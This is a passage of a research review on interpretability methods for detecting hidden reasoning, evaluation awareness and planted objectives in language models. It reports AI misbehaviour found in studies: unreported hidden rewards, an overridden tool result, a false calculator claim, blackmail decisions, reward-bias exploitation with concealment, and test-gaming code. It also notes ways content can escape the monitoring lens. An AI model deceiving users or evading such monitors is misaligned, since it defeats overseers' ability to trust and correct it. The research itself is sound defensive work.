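Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to score evaluation awareness. The score is the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with the output of an NLA at 792 points in Opus 4.6 transcripts, 198 of which the NLA had flagged. The score separated flagged from unflagged points with an AUC of 0.853. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more realistic lowered the score on all 11 sets, and clearly on eight.

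Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial wording also applies to this score. Donnelly and colleagues obtained a median AUC against a known label of 0.531 with Anthropic's readout and 0.717 with a longer word list.

The two tools also sometimes disagree. An automated investigator using the J-lens did about as well as one using an NLA on four of six transcripts. One of the other two was the conversation in which Opus 4.6 switched into Russian. The J-lens showed no Russian words at the early points in the prompt where the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian. Because the answer key came from the NLA, this counted as a failure of the J-lens, though the NLA could equally have been wrong.

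### Following a whole chain of thought

The readings so far each come from a few chosen tokens. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues used the J-lens to follow internal content through an entire chain of thought. They expected this content to develop in step with the visible text when the reasoning is faithful.

To compare the internal path with the visible one, they divided each chain into five equal stretches. For the internal path, they averaged the activations at sentence and clause boundaries in each stretch and scored the averages against the J-lens directions. For the visible path, they counted the words in the text and converted the counts to scores on the same directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two paths had more similar shapes in faithful chains than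 in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

The detector they built, VERITAS, does not use the visible path. It learns what the internal path of a faithful chain looks like:

1. Take pairs of chains that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. Subtract their average activations at each layer and stretch.
2. Find the words whose J-lens directions best match these differences. On one dataset they included "text", "provided" and "assess".
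3. For a new chain, measure how well the activations match each word's direction, r = cos(h̄, v), at each layer and stretch.
4. Record where the match is strong, which words produce it and how steadily it changes across layers and stretches. A logistic regression then predicts whether the chain is faithful.

Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on BonaFide, a collection of hint tests, and on four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, where experts had labelled the chains. The table gives the results with activations from Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. "Answer tracing" tracks the model's probability for the answer as the chain proceeds.

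| Dataset | Chains | Unfaithful | Model as judge | Last-token probe | Answer tracing | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 | 87.5% | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.852 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | 22.9% | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.668 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA (deduction) | 400 | 31.8% | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA | 389 | 28.0% | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 161 | 40.4% | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.545 | 0.641 |

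VERITAS averaged 0.749 here and 0.737 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. It also beat the other baselines on average, including perplexity and a test that cuts the reasoning short.

Some of VERITAS's lead comes from how Wang and colleagues set up the comparison. They gave the rarer class extra weight when training VERITAS but not when training the probes, which matters on a dataset that is 87.5% unfaithful. They also reported the version of VERITAS with the best balanced accuracy. AUC does not depend on the classification threshold, and on BonaFide one of the plain probes had a slightly higher AUC than VERITAS (0.898 to 0.883). Over all five datasets, VERITAS still averaged 0.789, compared with 0.695 for answer tracing. The judge was a weak baseline, with only seven or eight billion parameters.

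The labels are a bigger problem. A careful reader could assign BonaFide's labels from the text, because every chain ends in the wrong answer that a hint suggested and counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. In FaithCoT-Bench, the labels are experts' judgements of the chains. The experts agreed closely with each other, but that does not establish what the model computed.

Most of the activations also came from models that had not written the chains. Ten models produced the BonaFide chains, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the rest. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded their activations. As with the probe in *AgentDecept*, these activations cannot contain a motive that another model left out of its text. VERITAS may be good at recognising reasoning that readers would call unfaithful. To show that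 it detects concealment, researchers would have to run it on the activations of the model that wrote the chain, with labels that a reader could not infer from the text.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so in the blackmail scenario it showed "black", which the reader had to recognise as the start of "blackmail". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which could stand for photoperiodism or several other words. Gurnee and colleagues built a version for about 12,700 common words, including long ones, by averaging the activations just before each word would naturally appear. This version finds "blackmail" directly, but it sometimes shows the model's final answer without the steps before it. Neither version shows how concepts are related, so a list with "user", "lie" and "suspect" would not reveal who suspects whom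 of lying.

J-lens readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read what they contain. Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense to the researchers.

The matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub> is also only an approximation. Each Jacobian describes the effect of a very small change, and it varies with the prompt and the position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes sorting the activations at each layer into eight clusters and calculating a separate average for each cluster. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the method favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose influence grows consistently through the layers. A feature whose effect varies with context may cancel out in the average, as the link between "fake" and "code"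 did in the toy example. If a model used a concept in a deception only under special conditions, the J-lens could miss that use.

A model can use information without putting it in a form it could report, and this is the most serious limitation for detecting concealed reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked for the width, it answered correctly, and numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

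Gurnee and colleagues suggest that well-practised computations can bypass the J-space, and they warn that a misaligned behaviour could do the same if training reinforced it enough. For example, a model might cheat out of habit without representing "cheat" in a form the J-lens can read. New, multi-step plans are more likely to be visible to the J-lens, because the ablation experiments suggest that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space.

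Models also have some control over what appears in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while ignoring a concept that the prompt had mentioned. The concept appeared in the J-space much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant than when the prompt only mentioned it. Forbidding the model to think about it made little difference. Instructions alone can therefore weaken a signal that the J-lens relies on, although this is far from hiding a plan from a monitor.

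An empty reading can therefore be hard to interpret. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept false statements, then used the J-lens to look for remaining disbelief. Words related to falsity did not show up in a way that suggested any. This is better evidence than the model's own assurance, but the result would have been the same if the model's disbelief took a form that the J-lens cannot read.

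## How can one show that hidden content drove the answer?

A model can represent something without using it. For example, in the model organism that secretly exploited scoring biases, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" on every kind of prompt, but it could not show which answers this objective affected. A chain of thought that leaves out such content conceals reasoning only if the content affected what the model did.

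Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, distinguished between hidden content being present and affecting the output in a model with the same kind of hidden objective. They studied features, components of a model's activity that each tend to stand for one concept. A feature for the scoring biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. One supposed bias favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%, so the features had been helping to produce it.

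Another supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient in a soup, but features for ordinary cooking contributed most to that answer, apparently because training had made chocolate a habitual answer. The bias features contributed only weakly, though steering against them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

### Changing the activations

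Researchers test whether a model used hidden content by changing an activation and comparing the model's answers before and after. The table lists the usual methods, where h is the activation and v is a unit vector that represents the content.

| Method | New activation | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h · v)v | The answer depended on the content |
| Steering | h + αv | The content can influence the answer |
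| Patching | The activation from another run | The difference between the runs at that point affects the answer |

Adding content is weaker evidence than removing it. Steering a model strongly enough towards "penguin" may put penguins into an answer that had nothing to do with them. Even so, steering can support a finding that rests on other evidence. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses it alongside probes to argue that an instruction-tuned model's answer is often settled before it writes any reasoning.

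Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare their steering direction with a random one. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that controls whether a model uses a written step. On competition mathematics, steering a Nemotron model to ignore a faulty step corrected 91.2% of its wrong answers, but a random vector corrected 76.5%. In the opposite test, which was more convincing, steering made the model follow a previously ignored error in 39.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% for a random vector.

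If ablating the hidden content leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have used it. Lindsey and colleagues found that models usually reach an output by several routes at once. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by way of Texas and partly through a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If one route is blocked, the other can still produce the answer.

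Patching gives clearer results when researchers know in advance what the new answer should be. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and questions that required following two to six of them. The model wrote down each intermediate name as a step. The test went as follows:

1. Run the model on a puzzle and keep the run if the answer is correct.
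2. Change one fact in the prompt, so that one step leads to a different name, and run the model again.
3. Save the activations at the tokens where the second run states the new name.
4. Return to the original run and substitute these activations where it states the old name.
5. Check whether the final answer becomes the one that the new name leads to.

The text still contains the old name, so a reader following the written steps would expect the old answer. Patching activations at layer 8 of Qwen3-4B changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched the same activations into a random position. By layer 20 of 36 the effect had disappeared, probably because later tokens had already received the name from earlier layers.

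Editing the name in the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on a step, since the model may just reread the altered text. Part of the gap between text editing and patching could also arise because the patch leaves the old name in the layers below it. Even patching the fact in the prompt, which should be about as effective as patching can be, worked only 83% of the time.

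### Attribution graphs

Patching requires a guess about what to change. An attribution graph helps researchers form that guess by mapping which features contributed to one output token, and by how much. A layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph like this:

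1. Train a substitute for the MLPs that reproduces their outputs using a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt, record the active features and copy the attention pattern from the original model. Add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.
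4. Discard the features and links that contribute little to the output. This typically removes nine in ten features and loses about 20% of the explanation.
5. Name the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
6. Suppress these groups in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

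A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>

where a<sub>s</sub> is the activity of s and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of the link. Suppose a feature for "4" has an activity of 3 and a link of 0.5 to a feature for "0.8", while a feature for "divide by 5" has an activity of 2 and a link of 0.4. They contribute 1.5 and 0.8, so the "0.8" feature receives a total input of 2.3, about two-thirds of it from the "4".

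Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to compare three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two of them needed the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly.

| Problem | What the model writes | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation that uses the square root of 64 | The same calculation |
| Cosine of 23423 | That it used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
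| Cosine of 23423, times 5, where the user got 4 by hand | That the cosine is 0.8, so the answer is 4 | The 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 |

In the last case, the model worked backwards. It needed a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5, so it wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked the figure might attribute the difference to rounding.

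Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion, while in the square root problem it still reached the correct answer. Varying the hint requires no access to activations, but the graph also shows the step where the hint entered the reasoning.

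The case where the model claimed to use a calculator is less certain. It had no calculator, so the claim was false, but the graph could have missed some real computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest the model might, for example, have favoured digits that are common in cosines.

### What a graph leaves out

The cosine graph does not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method copies the attention pattern from the original model. It can follow information from one token to another but cannot explain why the model moved it. This is a serious limitation for multiple-choice questions. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, so attribution graphs may help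 little with them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a newer method, ACC++, that identifies the signals behind each attention decision from a single run, without a substitute model.

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they can miss a feature that matters because it was suppressed. Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and which familiar names switch off. If training had taught a model to suppress an admission in a similar way, the graph would omit it unless researchers already suspected it and added the inactive feature themselves.

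The substitute model is another source of error. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first, and the errors grew over successive layers. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published a selection of the successes. Each graph also covers only one output on one prompt. The cosine example therefore shows that a model can reason backwards from a hint while appearing to calculate, but not how often this happens.

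### A tool result and a reward in Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined graphs with NLA descriptions to investigate an omission by Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the system prompt, the user could not see the tool's output, but the model should report results accurately.

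The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the question and used that number instead of the tool's output, 492. The attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, and when Opus wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output. So the hidden calculation probably determined the answer. A stronger test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether Opus then reports 492.

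In another experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. Without the formula it always gave an odd number, so the formula affected the answer. The NLA descriptions contained references to the reward for even numbers, which suggests how the formula had this effect.

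To test this explanation, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token at the end of the formula. The NLA's reconstructor, AR, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the difference gave a steering vector:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

They averaged Δ over five descriptions and added the average at that token only. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers.

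This is the kind of test that Šekrst and Geld propose for disputed descriptions. It is more persuasive than a similar experiment in which the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in descriptions of a half-written poem. The new rhyme appeared only about half the time, and the vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Changing "reward" to "penalty" affected which numbers the model chose, even though the edit did not include a new answer.

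A vector for "penalty" could still have made Opus more careful to obey the user, without changing how it interpreted the formula. Rewarding odd numbers instead could test this, because reversing the formula's meaning should then make odd answers less common. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and other small details, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

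### An error signal with no proven use

Activations can also contain information about a model's mistakes that the model does not seem to act on. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUC of 0.787 after the first written step, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the words of that step. The model stated nearly the same confidence in wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as in correct ones (4.87).

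To check whether the probe was only recognising hard problems, Yuan and colleagues had the model try the same problems several times. Wrong attempts received an average error score of 0.481, compared with 0.278 for correct ones. The probe's advantage of about 0.20 over the text classifier may still be overstated, because the classifier relied on word frequencies, and a capable language model reading the same step might have done better.

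They then tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers. They steered against the error direction, chose the attempt with the lowest error score, asked the model to retry solutions the probe had flagged, and patched in activations from correct solutions. None of this helped much, and they concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The table gives the model's accuracy in the patching experiments.

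| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with those from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
| Mix the two equally | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction (strength 0.5) | 65% | 47% |

The drop to 0% is weak evidence about the error signal, because the mixed activations made the model's output incoherent. Choosing between attempts and asking for a retry test whether the signal is useful to researchers, not whether the model uses it. Subtracting the error direction comes closest to testing whether the model uses the signal. It made no difference to the smaller model and raised the larger one's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the figures for the larger model are multiples of one-fifteenth, so this rise may be two more correct answers out of fifteen.

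The signal may therefore have no effect, but the experiments do not establish this. They measured only accuracy, and a model could use the signal for something else, such as deciding whether to check its work. If the signal has no effect, the model's high stated confidence may still mislead a user, but the chain of thought has not concealed a reason for the answer.

### Decorative and load-bearing steps

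Written reasoning can also be present without being used. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no effect on the answer. To measure this, they slightly alter the numbers in the step and record how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too:

N = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

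S = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½(|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the model needs the step, and S measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the rest of the reasoning is unreliable. If altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 70% when the rest of the chain is intact, and from 40% to 10% when the rest is altered, the score is ½(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.25.

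Zhao and colleagues counted steps with a score of 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, these made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron's chains left most of its accuracy intact. Some of the decorative steps were self-checks, so the presence of a self-check is poor evidence that it influenced the answer.

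The share of decorative steps depends on how hard the problem is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
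|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama mostly ignored the errors on school mathematics but often followed them on harder tasks. The DeepSeek model, trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, was much less likely to follow them. The type of error differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also altered numbers in difficult arithmetic problems. Gemma then went wrong in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for similar changes in school mathematics. Human annotators found a smaller difference between the original datasets, putting the share for hard reasoning at 24% in a random sample, compared with 44% from the automatic labels.

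Probes could predict fairly well whether Gemma would follow an error, but steering along a single probe direction never reliably changed its behaviour. Steering along eight directions together, at the strongest setting, changed its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. The researchers could likewise read the error signal in Qwen but did not have much control over it.

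Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's puzzle results seem to contradict the link with difficulty. Qwen3-4B relied on its written steps about equally at every length, while for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the share of successful patches fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six. But a patch counts as successful only if the model gives one particular new answer, and a weak model may make a mistake before reaching it. The 1.7B model's score on the text-editing test also fell with length, which supports this explanation.

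Patching can also show what written reasoning adds to the activations. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

All these results concern whether the text affects the answer, not whether it is accurate. The 0.8 in the cosine problem probably affected the answer, since the model then multiplied it by 5, but it was still misleading.

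### From cause to intent

Even when an experiment shows that hidden content drove an answer, the model may not have been trying to hide it. Barez and colleagues discuss how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its attribution graph shows a calculation combined with something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation leaves out the lookup, which affects the answer, but there is no sign that the model is deliberately hiding it. The model may just have learned to explain arithmetic differently from how it calculates.

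The timing of hidden content can help distinguish a plan from a reaction. In the rigged-tool case, the NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but did not plan to deceive the user. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the NLA missed no signs of deception at earlier tokens.

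A stated motive also needs testing. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning in which models decide to blackmail someone and resampled it to remove particular kinds of sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that set out a plan mattered more. A monitor that took the self-preservation sentences at face value would probably have misidentified the cause. Resampling cannot rule out that the motive still operated in the activations without appearing in the text.

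Showing that a model intends to hide its reasoning would require an experiment that measures what the model discloses. In the odd-number case, researchers changed how Opus seemed to interpret the reward and counted how often it gave an odd number. To test for deliberate concealment, they could look for a representation of how a reader would react to an admission, remove it, and see whether Opus starts to mention the reward.

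## Do the tools work when the right answer is known?

Experiments on activations can show that hidden content affected one answer, but not how often a tool misses such content or reports it when it is absent. To measure those errors, researchers need cases where they already know what the model recognised or intended.

Researchers don't know the right answer for an ordinary model because they can't observe its beliefs directly. Asking the model about a belief changes the prompt and may introduce the idea. The origin of a prompt doesn't show what the model believes either. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a real user may be testing the model with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around its safety training), and that a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

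Deception is even harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling a response deceptive involves a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. They give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, but more likely it has learned a fixed response to her name. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe about Alice and check whether its answers change.

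Model organisms solve part of this problem, because researchers know which property they trained into the model.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Most model organisms have a property that stays the same in every conversation. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label for each response, since a model may recognise one prompt as a test and not the next. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep the subject out of its reasoning. The training had four stages:

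1. GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents about an invented company, Guild AI, whose "X100" models add the sign when they believe they are under evaluation. The researchers trained Qwen on these documents.
2. They collected Qwen's responses to benchmark questions and to real user prompts from a collection called WildChat. They kept the benchmark responses that had the sign and the WildChat responses that did not.
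3. Qwen was still discussing the sign at length in its reasoning. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cut every remark about the sign or about evaluation, and the researchers trained Qwen on 5,000 of the edited responses.
4. They then trained Qwen on 31,644 pairs of responses to prefer the edited version to the original. In half of the pairs, the original also had the sign where it didn't belong, or lacked it where it did.

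After the first stage, the sign appeared in the reasoning of 56% of responses to a subset of the test prompts. At the end, it appeared in the reasoning of 0.5% of responses to the full set. The model still used the sign in its answers, most reliably when the system prompt said it was an X100 model. The table shows how often the model used the sign in its answers with that system prompt alone and with a sentence about evaluation added.

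| Prompts | No added sentence | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Not currently being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated workplaces) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

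The large effect of the added sentences is the main evidence that the sign depends on the idea of evaluation and not just on the form of the question. The steering results also support this, since pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.9%.

Donnelly and colleagues also compared the trained model's use of the sign with what the original Qwen had written about the same prompts. The trained model used the sign 72.4% of the time when the original had said that a question looked like a test, and 16.5% of the time otherwise. It used the sign less often when the original had suspected that the user was testing it (10.6%, compared with 23.7% otherwise). The sign therefore tracks recognition of exam-like questions rather than suspicion about the user's motives.

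The training against written remarks worked fairly well. A judge model checked the reasoning behind 714 responses that had the sign and found that 93 described the question as test-like. If the sign is a correct label, the disclosure rate is 13%, and the other 621 responses are the kind of case an interpretability tool would need to catch.

### How the tools scored

Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring Jacobian lens readings, and an activation oracle. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They built every tool on the original Qwen, so the sign's meaning could not have influenced any of them. They took readings at 11 points between the start of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, always before the sign appeared.

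The tools did best at the last token before the reasoning begins. The table gives the AUC at that token for the best version of each tool. EvalAwareBench consists of harmful requests with cues that suggest a test, and Triggers consists of harmful tasks with placeholders and other hints of an artificial setting.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
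| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools reliably detects unverbalised evaluation awareness. The variation between rows supports this conclusion. The Jacobian lens did well on ordinary conversations but did no better than guessing on Triggers, and an evaluator with a new set of prompts would not know in advance which result to expect.

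The scores on BIG-Bench Hard may also overstate how well the tools work. Prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a tool could do well by detecting the prompt's layout.

Choosing the best version of each tool after seeing the results raises the scores further. As a control, Donnelly and colleagues put 12 neutral directions through the same procedure as the probes. At this token, the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores had a median of 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661, so the probe's result could be luck. The oracle also had only a small advantage over a copy of Qwen without the oracle training, which reached 0.580 when the researchers chose its best version in the same way.

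Probes built from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", had median scores between 0.45 and 0.56. Such probes had reached 0.81 on Montoya and colleagues' main coding model. A good score on one model organism is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on another.

The tools did even worse on the reasoning. A quarter of the way through it, the versions in the table had medians between 0.50 and 0.53. The model may have worked out whether it was in a test while reading the prompt, and then had no need to represent the answer at every later token. If so, someone who samples a few tokens of reasoning would find nothing, even though recognizing the test still determined whether the sign appeared.

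If the scores for responses with and without the sign followed two bell curves of the same width, the best median AUC, 0.717, would correspond to a sensitivity of about 20% at a false positive rate of 5%. Correcting the flag rate for these errors involves dividing by 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of about seven points in s, the share of interactions where the model recognises a test. The correction would be useless on Triggers, where the sensitivity would barely exceed the false positive rate.

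### Finding a planted objective

Tools that read activations have done better at working out what is wrong with a model as a whole. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set this task using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

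The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model, and in some runs it could also search the training data or use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks an activation down into features from a large learned set. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Finding individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough.

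In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to display one of its habits, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions of the habit as a known bias of reward models.

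The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not mention the invented study. In earlier experiments, an SAE helped agents win only when its training text included documents about the study. An auditor of a real model may not have the equivalent documents.

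The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under audit. Its parameters contained what that model had learned about the study, so the idea might have come from them rather than from the activations. However, NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the descriptions depended at least partly on the activations. The source may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote a particular answer.

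The grading may also have favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had extended an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is reasonable but benefits tools that produce such evidence. The NLA did not help agents find many more of the habits, and its value depended on which training data they could search. When they could search only the first stage of training, which included the documents about the invented study, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA added nothing. When they could search the later stages too, they tended to look there for the cause and succeeded less often, but the NLA raised their success rate.

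### Audits of many models

One model with one objective is a narrow basis for judging a tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, some with a weaker method and some with a stronger one. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

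The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not read activations. With that tool, another model wrote many pieces of text for the target to continue, outside the usual conversation format.

The value of five tools that read or alter activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. On models given the stronger training against confession, agents did slightly worse with the tools.

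Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model wrote programs that just returned the expected test outputs. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The result of an audit can therefore depend on the investigator's skill as well as the tool.

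In other cases, reading the model's internals worked, but a simpler method worked just as well. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that only generated prompts.

### Secrets and lies

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with models that used a secret but denied having it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model had to guess the secret from a single response and a tool's output.

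The most effective methods write the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With direct questions about the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs also helped in these two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it.

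Attempts to classify individual lies have been less successful. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies from open models. On kinds of lies outside the training data, these detectors did barely better than models only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors.

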